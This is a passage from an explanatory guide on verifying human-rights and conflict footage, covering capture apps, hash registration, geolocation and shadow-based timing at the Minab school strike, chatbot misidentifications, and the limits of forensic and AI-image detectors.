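Investigators can shorten that undocumented period by obtaining the file from the person who filmed it, because the copy on a platform usually carries less information. Facebook, X, Signal and WhatsApp remove metadata for privacy reasons, according to Gallina, Romy and Gkioni in *A Journey through the Many Faces of Accountability*. A family photograph could otherwise reveal the home address of the person who posts it. When a platform re-encodes a video, any metadata in the downloaded copy describes the new file, so the creation date may be the day of the upload. Compression also discards fine detail, which can make a badge or number plate unreadable and weaken the traces that forensic software looks for. Investigators who can reach the person who filmed should ask for the file straight from the phone, sent as a document rather than as a picture.

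Platforms also delete evidence. OHCHR warns that graphic material, which can be the best proof of a crime, is among the most likely to disappear. The Syrian Archive, which Syrian activists and their colleagues set up to save recordings of abuses by every side in the war, saw this happen in 2017, when YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos and removed many that Syrians had posted to document attacks. A killing can look much the same in a propaganda film and in a witness's recording. YouTube restored some of the material after archivists and others protested, but uploaders who had died or gone to prison could not appeal for themselves.

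By 2019 the Syrian Archive had gathered more than 1.4 million videos, according to Mehandru and Koenig's *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*. Its copies survive when YouTube closes an account. However, an archive that copies videos from a platform cannot recover metadata lost in the upload.

### Phone cameras and capture apps

An ordinary phone camera writes the time, the phone model and, if the owner allows it, the GPS position into each photograph. Anyone with free software can change these entries. Capture apps collect more data and make it harder to alter.

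The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, the best-known app for recording footage that can later be authenticated, in 2015. According to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*, the app records the GPS position, the date and time, the phone's movement, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, and adds a hash. Mehandru and Koenig note that it takes the date and place from three different sources, so a user who merely reset the phone's clock would leave a discrepancy. Users must upload footage to the project's server before they can share it, which gives the project a master copy to compare with later versions.

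ProofMode, from a group of developers called the Guardian Project, also gathers data from the phone, and it registers each picture's hash and time with third parties. Tella encrypts recordings on the phone. Alimardani and Rigot recommend both because they let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

Sensor data can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. WITNESS's *Making Your Metadata Matter* (2020) warns that an app that cannot get a GPS reading may use the last position in its memory, which could be miles away. One photograph may even carry two positions miles apart, which an opposing lawyer would use to challenge it. WITNESS advises people to test an app in a safe place, with mobile data and Wi-Fi switched off, before relying on it during an internet shutdown.

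The eyeWitness app can show where and when a phone was recording, but not whether the scene in front of it was genuine. It would attach an accurate time and place to a film of actors, or to a film of a screen playing a generated video. Gallina and colleagues, who worked for the project, therefore go too far when they describe the authenticity of its footage as "unquestionable to any judge".

The first court to admit eyeWitness footage was a military tribunal in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in 2018. It tried two commanders of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel militia, for attacks on two villages in May 2012. According to the Justice Info article *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, the attackers killed 14 people in Lumenje and about 30 in Kamananga. The tribunal convicted both men of crimes against humanity for murder and torture, and of war crimes for looting and burning,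 and sentenced them to life in prison.

The app did not exist at the time of the attacks. The footage showed lawyers visiting a mass grave, so the metadata could establish the date of that visit and the location of the grave, but not who had killed the people buried there. A later Justice Info article, *Mass atrocities?*, noted that the full written judgment was still unavailable, so nobody could tell how far the footage had contributed to the convictions. According to *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes*, TRIAL International, which supported the victims, had worked with WITNESS beforehand to train judges and lawyers to recognise authentic digital images. A defence lawyer could reasonably object that the victims' supporters provided this training, though the judges may well have needed it.

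Lawyers who worked on the case for the victims are more cautious than the app's promoters, and write in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* that an app cannot make up for poor documentation. To prove a crime against humanity, prosecutors must show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and accurate coordinates on one photograph do little to prove that.

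Users had recorded 100,000 items with the eyeWitness app by October 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone* (2026). Far fewer legal results are known. Courts in Kharkiv heard four cases in 2022 about damaged property and destroyed financial documents, according to a 2025 summary on humanrightsdefenders.blog. In Britain, footage of demolitions in the West Bank supported a complaint against the machinery maker JCB. The government body that handled the complaint found that JCB had no human rights policy and had not checked its supply chain for abuses, and JCB then adopted a policy. Gallina and colleagues reported in 2023 that users in Nigeria had documented more than 70 attacks, none of which appeared to have led to a prosecution.

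### Starling Lab and the schools of Kharkiv

Anyone who can secretly alter a file in an archive may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. Starling Lab, a research centre created by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, addresses this by storing hashes with outsiders. In June 2022 the lab and Hala Systems, a company that develops technology to protect civilians, sent the ICC prosecutor a dossier on Russian attacks on schools in Kharkiv. USC Shoah Foundation's *Starling Lab and Hala Systems file Cryptographic Submission of Evidence* (2022) called it the first court submission of its kind.

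The work began with 144 Telegram posts from 2 to 16 March 2022 that showed artillery fire in places researchers could identify. The lawyers chose five attacks on educational buildings, according to a CNN report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Simon, who helped lead the work, explains the method in *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC*. The team archived each page in a form that investigators can still browse, and signed it with the digital certificates that identify the two organisations' websites. It then registered the files' hashes on two public blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy, which makes entries very hard to backdate. Anyone can later recompute a file's hash to confirm that the file existed by the registration date and has not changed since.

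A second submission, in January 2023, added photographs of Schools 17 and 35. Starling hired local people to take them with ProofMode because the Telegram posts did not show details such as shrapnel marks on a wall. A pro-Russian Telegram channel claimed that soldiers of Ukraine's Azov Battalion had been in School 17, which could have made the building a lawful target. The team also archived this claim and disputed it in its submission. This was good practice because a ledger could not be used to establish whether soldiers had been there.

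The submissions did not put the method before a judge, because Article 15 of the court's statute lets the prosecutor receive information from outside groups and decide what to do with it. Simon concedes that the court's flexible rules do not strictly require such precautions and that the prosecutor's staff were unfamiliar with them. He argues for them because trials may take place decades later, when cheap generative AI has changed what people trust. This is a good reason to register hashes early, but the organisations involved also have to last. A coalition that Starling launched on the day of the submission had support from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt five months later.

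### Protecting the person who filmed

The data that make a recording credible can also identify whoever made it. Coordinates may lead to a particular house. ProofMode signs pictures with a key stored on the phone, and Simon notes that photographers could prove a picture was theirs by producing the phone. Police who seized the phone could also use it to prove who took the picture.

The eyeWitness app keeps its footage out of the phone's ordinary gallery. It also has a "destruct" feature that deletes the app and its contents in an emergency, according to Opinio Juris' *New app facilitates evidence collection for atrocity crimes* (2015). These features could help at a checkpoint like those in Iran, where guards searched phones for protest footage. But deleting the app destroys anything the user has not yet uploaded, and uploading requires a connection that the government may have cut.

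People who appear in recordings are also at risk. Wayne Jordash, an international criminal lawyer, met a man in the refugee camps of Bangladesh who was filming victims of sexual violence without hiding their identity. Jordash thinks lawyers should teach such people to film properly instead of telling them to stop. IICI's *Release of the Open-Source Practitioner's Guide to the Murad Code* (2025) announced guidance for investigators on safely gathering and using material of this kind that they find online.

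Investigators can withhold identifying data without breaking the custody record if they remove it only from a copy. They hash the complete original and store it encrypted. They then make a public version, perhaps with a blurred face and no coordinates, and give it its own hash. In the custody log, they record who made this version, from which original, and what they removed and why, which explains why the two hashes differ. Starling similarly published only the hashes and kept the files encrypted.

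Sometimes an outsider needs to confirm one detail, such as the hour of filming, without learning the photographer's name. An archivist can hash each detail separately and publish the hashes. A plain hash would not protect a name, because anyone with a list of the town's residents could hash every name and look for a match. The archivist therefore adds a long random number to each detail before hashing it, and discloses that number only to people entitled to the detail.

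Whoever holds the original files can still see everything in them. Hackers may steal that information, a government may press the holder for it, and a court may order its disclosure to the accused. Before handing over a file, the person who filmed it should know who can decrypt the original and which courts could demand it.

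## Checking the source, place and time of a recording

The custody log for the Velin bridge video begins on 4 May, when an investigator copied it. To learn what happened before then, investigators look for the first upload and any older copies, and compare the scene with maps, the position of the sun and other people's recordings. These checks test the caption's claims rather than the image data, so they work equally well against videos that are generated, staged, or old and given a new caption.

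Malachy Browne co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he says the team first asks whether an event happened, then what exactly happened, and then who did it. Reporters asked these questions in much the same order after missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

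### Earlier copies and the account behind a post

New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) is a journalist's account of checking a video of a crowd screaming outside a partly collapsed building. (The IRGC is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.) The journalist found the video on Telegram on the first morning of the war, took screenshots from several points in it, and ran each through Google, Bing and Yandex, which can search for pages containing the same or a similar picture. The oldest copies dated from that day.

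A copy older than the claimed event would have disproved the caption. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the caption is true, because search engines miss private messages and many Telegram channels, and a newly generated video has no older copies.

The same kind of search also discredited a picture used to blame Iran. Accounts that support restoring the Iranian monarchy said a Guards rocket had misfired and hit the school, and they posted a picture of the supposed launch. An X user, Ali Noorani, established that the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. It also showed snow-capped mountains, which nobody would see from Minab. The next day similar accounts shared a screenshot from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel in which the Guards appeared to confess.

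Investigators also ask whether the person behind an account could have been at the scene, what the account posted before and where its owner is based. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, told PolitiFact that some accounts take on a new identity with each crisis. Sometimes the owner admits that an image is fabricated. The British MP Zarah Sultana and many others shared a picture of parents leaning over body bags, presenting it as the funeral of the Minab children. Full Fact traced it to an account whose owner said they had shared an AI-generated photo "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

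An account's record cannot settle the matter by itself, because a propagandist can post a genuine photograph.

### Working out where

Geolocation means using what a recording shows to work out where someone made it. The investigator lists fixed features in the picture, such as rooflines, junctions, walls and large trees, then searches satellite images for a place where they all appear in the same arrangement. Matching several features narrows the search, because thousands of streets have a red roof, but perhaps only one has a kerb with a particular pattern beside three trees at the right spacing, in front of a building with the right outline.

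A source told the New Lines journalist that the school stood beside a Guards navy base on Resalat Boulevard. The journalist searched along the boulevard in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about half an hour and found a likely match, based on the trees and the outline of the building. By then someone on Telegram had matched the trees, the kerb and the building to a satellite image, which sped up the confirmation. Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and one who goes by Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. New Lines presents the three results as independent, although the journalist's drew partly on the Telegram match. Even so, people who reach the same location separately are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

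Satellite images on online maps can also be altered, or older than people claim. Someone hid a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps under repeated squares of copied trees. Other companies' images showed the buildings, so Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, recommends comparing suppliers. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is research that uses publicly available material.) In late September 2026, viral posts and news articles stated that Google had updated its satellite images of Gaza. Godin (2026), in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, reported that the images were not entirely new, and obtained more recent ones.

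In July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth, the program many investigators use as their reference. Google paused the feature after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). Their concern was understandable, because the feature let users make a false satellite view in the same program that others would use to check it.

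### Working out when

Chronolocation means using what a recording shows to work out when it was made. The simplest method is to find one image from before the event and one from after it. A satellite image showed the Minab school intact at 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the attack appeared on social media at 11:47, so Human Rights Watch (2026) could place the strike within those 84 minutes. Construction visible in a recording can also set its earliest possible date. The school's courtyard had a marked football pitch by August 2017, and a video showing its white lines cannot be older than the pitch.

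The sun's position can show the time of day. Suppose that in the invented video from the Velin bridge, a post 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 2.4 metres long on level ground. The height divided by the length is 0.75, which is the tangent of about 37 degrees, so the sun was about 37 degrees above the horizon.

That angle alone is almost useless, because the sun passes through it somewhere on Earth at every moment. The investigator needs the place, which geolocation supplies, and the date, here 3 May. Let the bridge lie at 45 degrees north. The height of the sun, *h*, then follows from a standard formula:

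sin *h* = sin *φ* × sin *δ* + cos *φ* × cos *δ* × cos *H*

Here *φ* is the latitude and *δ* is the sun's declination, the latitude at which it is directly overhead that day, which is about 15.6 degrees north on 3 May. *H* is the angle the Earth turns between the moment of filming and solar noon, when the sun is highest. Substituting the numbers gives 0.600 = 0.190 + 0.681 × cos *H*, so cos *H* is 0.602 and *H* is 53 degrees. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the filming took place about three hours and 32 minutes from solar noon.

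The sun therefore stood at the right height twice that day, 3 hours 32 minutes before solar noon and the same time after it. If solar noon at the bridge fell at 12:57 p.m. local time, those times were 9:25 a.m. and 4:29 p.m. The shadow would point slightly north of west in the morning and slightly north of east in the afternoon. The investigator has already matched the bridge to a map, sees that the shadow points towards the eastern bank, and concludes that the time was about 4:29 p.m.

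"About" matters, because nobody holds a tape measure to a post in a phone video. If the height could be wrong by 10 centimetres either way and the shadow's length by 20, the answer spreads out:

| Height of post | Length of shadow | Height of sun | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 2.2 m | 41° | 4:05 p.m. |
| 1.8 m | 2.4 m | 37° | 4:29 p.m. |
| 1.7 m | 2.6 m | 33° | 4:50 p.m. |

A careful report would give the time as between about 4:05 and 4:50. Sloping ground adds to the error. If the shadow ran downhill by one metre in twenty, the true time would be about eleven minutes earlier than the calculated time. Around midday the sun's height gives only a rough time, because at this bridge it stays within one degree of its peak for more than an hour. The sun's direction changes quickly then, so the investigator would measure the shadow's direction instead.

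Shadows on 3 May and about 10 August are hard to tell apart because the sun follows the same path across the sky on both dates. A recording cannot be later than its first upload, and leaves, river levels or weather records may rule out earlier dates. Free websites do the calculation, but the investigator still has to estimate the lengths and judge the error.

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used this method at Minab. Shadows placed one video of the attacks between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. Shadows in another video, which showed the school smouldering, indicated an earlier time. These estimates were rough, but they were enough for Bellingcat to conclude that missiles had struck the school before the later wave of attacks nearby.

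### The graves at Minab

On 2 March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of a cemetery on X. It showed graves in rows of twenty, more than sixty of them already dug and dozens more marked in chalk. Araghchi wrote that they were for more than 160 girls killed in the bombing of the school.

According to Alimardani and Rigot, some accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called the picture AI-generated. In India, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party shared the photograph, and Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer who supports the governing BJP, replied that it showed Indonesia during Covid. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found that the reply had drawn more than 600,000 views. Jha made the same claim the next day about a different photograph of the same burial ground.

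People also put the question to chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* investigation, records that Google's Gemini and X's Grok identified the photograph as an image of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia.

Alt News started with a reverse image search, which led back to Araghchi's post. Reuters had published the same photograph on 2 March, crediting the Iranian authorities and a news agency, WANA. Iran's embassy in India had posted four more pictures of the burial ground, and Alt News matched one of them to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. This established the location, but all the pictures came from the Iranian government or through outlets working under it, and that government had an interest in the story.

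Satellite images provided a check that Iran did not control. Human Rights Watch obtained them from the American company Planet Labs. They show the cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school, where workers had begun preparing the soil in one plot on 1 March, less than a day after the attack. By 4 March, rows of fresh graves filled its upper half. Other images fit between these dates. A state news agency's video from 2 March shows the digging, aerial images from the same day show at least 100 new grave locations, and photographs from 3 March show funeral crowds and fourteen caskets already in the graves.

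To fake all this, a forger would have had to make a video and several photographs match one another and a foreign company's satellite images. An old picture from Indonesia could not have matched the cemetery.

Even a genuine photograph of graves does not establish how many people died. In *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, Eikdar (2026) accepted that images released on 3 March did not look AI-generated but objected that they showed far fewer than a hundred graves. Iranian state media put the toll at 168. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that figure, or that all the new graves were for victims of the school attack, and noted reports that at least two funerals took place elsewhere. Its researchers gathered 82 names from official lists, caskets and body bags, and at least 63 appeared to be those of children. The names are better evidence of the toll than the graves, though they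 account for only about half of the reported 168.

### Why a chatbot's answer is not a source check

Grok had already made a similar mistake about the school. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE published a genuine picture of the destruction, Grok linked it to a 2021 attack in Kabul in reply to users who asked about it. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, its answers repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax.

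Chatbots from different companies can make the same mistake. AFP (2025) reported that Grok gave a false origin for a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a girl in Gaza. Internet users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had printed the photograph, of manipulation. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also got the origin wrong, placing the photograph in Yemen, though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

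A chatbot bases its answer on patterns in its training data and sometimes on web pages it retrieves. On the day of an event, neither may include the picture. The chatbot can still give a specific place and date, perhaps because the picture resembles others, since rows of fresh graves look much alike from the air. Correcting it may not help. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that a user's objection does not change the model's training data or its alignment, the later stage of training that shapes which answers it favours.

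Since February 2026, Full Fact has asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about the claims it was checking, just before publishing each article. Some answers wrongly placed pictures in Iran or Israel, and one treated a fake council poster as official. Newer models may be more accurate, but the main difficulty is that a bare answer such as "Indonesia" gives readers no work to repeat. Alt News gave its readers a post, a date and two images to compare, so anyone could repeat its check.

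A lawyer and a chatbot both suggested Indonesia, but their agreement didn't confirm the location, because one could have been repeating the other, or both a common source. If a chatbot links to an older copy, the user can check its answer by opening the page and comparing the pictures. Hagin likewise told PolitiFact that users should follow a chatbot's sources and never rely on its summary alone.

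### Why generated scenes tend to fail, and when they might pass

An image generator can produce a convincing street in the style of a city, but it rarely reproduces the kerb, trees and walls of a particular address correctly. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared a supposed war photograph with real map images of the base. The layouts did not match, which suggested that AI had generated the whole picture. The false funeral scene from Minab also did not match the images of graves that Iran had released.

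Real events also tend to leave several recordings. An explosion large enough to light up a city should appear in videos from many phones on different streets, with the delay between flash and sound matching each phone's distance from the blast. If only one anonymous account has footage of such an explosion, the footage is suspicious, at least where people have working phones and an internet connection.

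A forger can avoid most of these problems by starting with a genuine photograph. The false "destroyed radar" in the *Tehran Times* had a believable layout because its maker altered a real satellite image. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) relays a warning about such "hybrid AI" images from the verification expert Henk van Ess. A single detail may be false, like the badge painted onto the gunman's sleeve in the altered copy of the Velin bridge video. Checks of the place and the shadows would find nothing wrong, because both are real. Without the original, an investigator would need a second person's recording of the same scene to find the change.

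A false recording may also pass these checks if it shows little that investigators can match. A bare cell or a close-up of a wound has no skyline or shadow for them to use. Forgers can calculate the sun's position as easily as investigators can, and a vague caption such as "near the front, this week" leaves little to disprove. A picture that passes every check is therefore only as well supported as the details investigators could test.

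### Al-Ahli hospital: genuine videos and no agreement

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion struck the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Bystanders filmed the flames, and later footage showed burnt cars and a crater in the car park. Early reports put the death toll in the hundreds. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike, and news organisations including *The New York Times* and CNN cited its statement. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which denied responsibility.

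The videos were authentic and the hospital's location was known. But some of the specialist teams that studied the videos, at large newsrooms and independent organisations, reached contradictory conclusions, and several published inaccurate or inconclusive findings, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* (2026). The Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos emerged, but kept its broader assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and *The New York Times* acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

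None of the videos clearly showed the cause the teams were trying to establish. Analysts disagreed about a light that a television camera had filmed in the sky shortly before the blast. Some took it for the rocket that fell on the hospital, while others concluded that it had burst miles away and was unrelated. A single camera gives the direction of such a light but not its distance. If a second camera elsewhere also filmed the light, an analyst can match the two recordings to the same instant, draw a line from each camera towards the light, and see where the lines cross. At five kilometres, an error of two degrees in one camera's direction moves its line by about 175 metres.

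Browne called the episode "disappointing" for open-source journalism and, in Abu-Fadel's account, told the Review that fancy graphics are no substitute for getting the reporting right. Readers had some reason to feel misled, because polished reconstructions made inferences about a missile's path look as certain as the location of the hospital, though the evidence for the path was much weaker.

Unlike the videos from Al-Ahli, the evidence from Minab included pictures of weapon fragments. Iranian media published the pictures, and Bellingcat identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, although it could not verify where they had been found. News organisations also identified the missile type from videos. President Trump denied that the United States was involved, but several outlets later reported that a US military investigation had concluded otherwise, according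 to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Even then questions remained, and the headline of Frankel (2026), *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, includes the words "we still don't know the full story".

### What went missing in 2026

Satellite pictures like those that confirmed the Minab graves soon became much harder to get. In March Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases, as The Decoder reports. On 4 April, at the US government's request, Planet began withholding all its images of the Middle East indefinitely. Vantor said the government was not responsible for its limits.

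Planet said it wanted to keep hostile forces from using the images to gain a tactical advantage. The concern has some merit, because an attacker can use a recent image of a damaged base to decide whether to fire again. But the block also covered the kind of images that journalists had used to investigate an American strike, and both companies have extensive contracts with the US government. GIJN quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

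A two-week delay would have held back the 1 March picture of the cemetery until 15 March, long after the claim about Indonesia had spread. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that the delay mainly makes his team less certain in the first days. Older images still help with geolocation, since most buildings and roads stay in place, but they cannot show new damage.

Iran's internet shutdown made it harder to reach witnesses. Traffic fell by 98 per cent on 28 February, according to measurements by the network company Cloudflare that Human Rights Watch cites. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or to families of the dead, and relied partly on two people who had. Amnesty International studied more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs of the same attack, but interviewed only three people, all outside Iran. During a shutdown, witnesses may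 also upload a video days after filming it, so the first upload no longer indicates the date. State media keep publishing, so a larger share of the surviving material comes from one side.

### How investigators describe the change

Browne began this work at Storyful, a Dublin company that verified social media footage for newsrooms, as uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011. Video was plentiful then, and the difficulty was knowing which of it to trust. In Abu-Fadel's summary of the Review's interviews, Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that there is now far less open-source footage from Iran and Gaza than there was from Syria and Ukraine, which leaves fewer recordings to compare.

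Costs have also risen. Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* recalls that an investigator once needed little more than a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but may now need expensive software. This matters most for small organisations, which are often closest to the victims.

Investigators disagree about how much they can still rely on older skills. Merlyn Thomas of BBC Verify says in Truth Tellers' *The Giant Eyeball* that "the most reliable tool that we still have are our eyes". Van Ess thinks that anyone who relies only on old-fashioned detective work or only on a detector will probably fail. Hybrid images support his view, since they would pass checks of place and time.

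Browne has responded to the loss of trust by publishing the method alongside the findings, sometimes as a separate article or a social media thread, so viewers can judge each step for themselves. Publishing the method also sometimes prompts people to come forward with information the team did not have.

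## Testing images, video, audio and documents for generation or editing

A picture can show a real street with real shadows and still contain an altered detail, which an examiner can find only by testing the file itself. Some tests check for traces left by a camera or microphone, and others for traces left by a generator or editing program. Nearly all work best on the original file from the device, which investigators often don't have.

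### Sensor noise

The pixels on a camera's sensor vary slightly in their sensitivity to light. A pixel that is 1 per cent too sensitive tends to record a brightness of 101 where its neighbours record 100. The pattern of these variations, called photo-response non-uniformity, stays with a sensor for years and differs even between two phones of the same model.

The phone's pattern is hard to see in a single photograph, because random noise of perhaps 3 units obscures a difference of 1. The examiner therefore takes many pictures with the phone, preferably of something plain such as a clear sky, and uses a filter to separate the noise in each from its content. Averaging the noise from 100 pictures cuts the random part to about 0.3 and leaves the fixed difference of 1. The examiner then extracts the noise from the questioned photograph and measures how closely it correlates with the phone's pattern.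 A strong correlation over millions of pixels links the photograph to that phone. If the correlation fails in only one area, such as a gunman's sleeve, somebody may have altered that area.

The test requires the phone, or a set of pictures known to come from it, and an examiner has neither for a video from an anonymous channel. Cropping and resizing move the pixels out of alignment with the reference pattern, and strong compression smooths the pattern away. Many phones merge several exposures into one picture, which can also disrupt it. Very dark areas carry little of the pattern, so an unaltered sleeve in shadow may fail the test. A forger who has collected enough of a photographer's published pictures can estimate the pattern and add it to a fake. A phone that films a screen also leaves its genuine pattern on the recording, even if the screen is showing a fake.

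### Compression history

To save a photograph as a JPEG, software divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a chosen step size. Larger step sizes make smaller files.

Saving a picture twice can leave gaps in these numbers. Suppose the first save used a step of 5, so the strengths are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The second save uses a step of 3 and records each strength as the nearest whole number of steps, which gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The values 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. If somebody pasted in a patch before the second save that had never gone through the first, the patch will contain all the values from 0 to 10. An examiner who plots the values area by area can see where the gaps are missing.

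Gaps across the whole picture show only that it was saved twice, which happens to most pictures shared online. A final save with much coarser steps hides the gaps, and so does resizing, which mixes pixels from neighbouring blocks.

Error level analysis is a cruder test of the same kind, available on free websites. The software resaves the picture at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one and brightens the difference. An area with a different compression history may stand out, but lettering, sharp edges and rough textures may also stand out in an unaltered picture. A screenshot ruins the test because the new file has its own compression history. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how people have misused error level images to discredit genuine news photographs.

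### Light, shadow and perspective

In a photograph taken in sunlight, straight lines drawn from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that cast it must all meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame. An examiner might draw these lines for a lamp post, a man's head and the corner of a roof. Since nobody can place the tip of a blurred shadow exactly, the examiner widens each line into a narrow wedge. If no point lies inside all the wedges, the sun cannot have cast all the shadows.

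Perspective allows a similar test. The kerbs and rooflines of a straight, level street are parallel, so in a photograph they must converge on one vanishing point. They did not converge on one point in the false picture of blood on a Tehran street.

Geometric tests, such as checking whether shadows agree, still work on compressed images because a blurry object still has a shadow. They need several objects with clear edges, so they cannot help with a close-up of a wound or a crowd under cloud. They also miss any edit that leaves the geometry unchanged, such as a badge painted onto a sleeve. The analyst must draw lines between shadows and the objects that cast them, because people are poor at judging by eye whether shadows agree.

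### Learned detectors

Most products sold as AI detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on large collections of real and generated images until they score the generated ones higher. The user sees the score, or a verdict based on whether it passes a threshold.

Generators leave several kinds of trace that a detection network can find. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical fingerprints in the output of particular generators, distortions where a new face meets the original head, and faces whose shape or lighting changes from one video frame to the next. Smoothing, colour matching and re-encoding can hide the obvious traces but sometimes add others.

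A detector may not recognise traces of a generator it was not trained on. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector that their own company, BitMind, sells. It recognised images from 18 of 21 generators almost perfectly but did much worse on one called Hourglass. Most current generators make a small internal version of a picture and then decode it to full size, whereas Hourglass works directly on the pixels. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step, though they note that it also caught some generators that lack this step.

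*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a combination of five detectors, three of which rely on fine detail that compression removes. The files that the combination misjudged were more compressed than the others, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36.

Small edits are even harder to detect, because a detector that gives the whole file one score bases it mostly on unaltered pixels. Other software scores small patches and maps the results, or compares the noise in one area with the noise in the rest of the picture. Miyachi and Uys tested their detector on fakes made with four inpainting tools, which fill in a selected part of a picture. At its normal threshold, the detector caught between 41 and 53 per cent of them.

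Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, found the originals of 20 edited images and tested 24 systems on both versions. For 17 of the 20, most systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, somebody had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the systems could tell the edited photograph from the original.

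### Sound

An examiner can turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and look for a break in the background noise or a sudden change in the room's echo. Recordings made near mains wiring may also contain a faint hum at about 50 hertz, or 60 in North America. The hum's frequency drifts slightly as demand on the electricity grid changes, and the drift is the same across the whole grid. If someone has logged the grid's frequency, the examiner can match the recording to a date and time. A jump in the hum may reveal a cut. A phone in an open field records no hum, and calls and voice messages often lose such low frequencies.

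A speaker's lips close for *p*, *b* and *m*, so examiners can check whether the lips in a video close on those sounds. A generated voice laid over real footage may fail this test, but so will a legitimate dubbed translation. Machine-learning detectors for speech look for traces of synthesis, much as image detectors do.

### How detectors do on files that people really shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on files that people had found suspicious in 2024. The files came from social media and users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. There were 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled them by tracing originals, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI.

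The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Freely available detectors had AUCs 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than in earlier academic tests, so many did little better than guessing. The best commercial tools classified 78 per cent of videos, 82 per cent of images and 89 per cent of audio correctly. The audio figure is inflated because the labellers had sometimes relied partly on commercial audio detectors.

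Part of the free tools' weakness came from their training. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned one of the same free image detectors more carefully and reached 81 per cent accuracy. Both results give little evidence of how detectors perform on pictures of ruins, smoke or mass graves, because Chandra and colleagues had removed every image and video without a realistic face from the test set.

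*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about American politics. The best commercial tool classified 93.5 per cent of the images correctly, but about 86 per cent of the images were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 86 per cent. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat that score on images, and none of the three tested on video beat the equivalent score for video. The test included only about 32 genuine images, too few to measure false alarms well.

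An October 2026 test by Yu and colleagues is closer to what an investigator of atrocities needs. They followed news events and fact-checks to collect 600 generated or edited images that had circulated, and compared them with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Public affairs and conflict was the largest category. Ten specialised image detectors caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models, of the kind used in chatbots, caught 52 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent.

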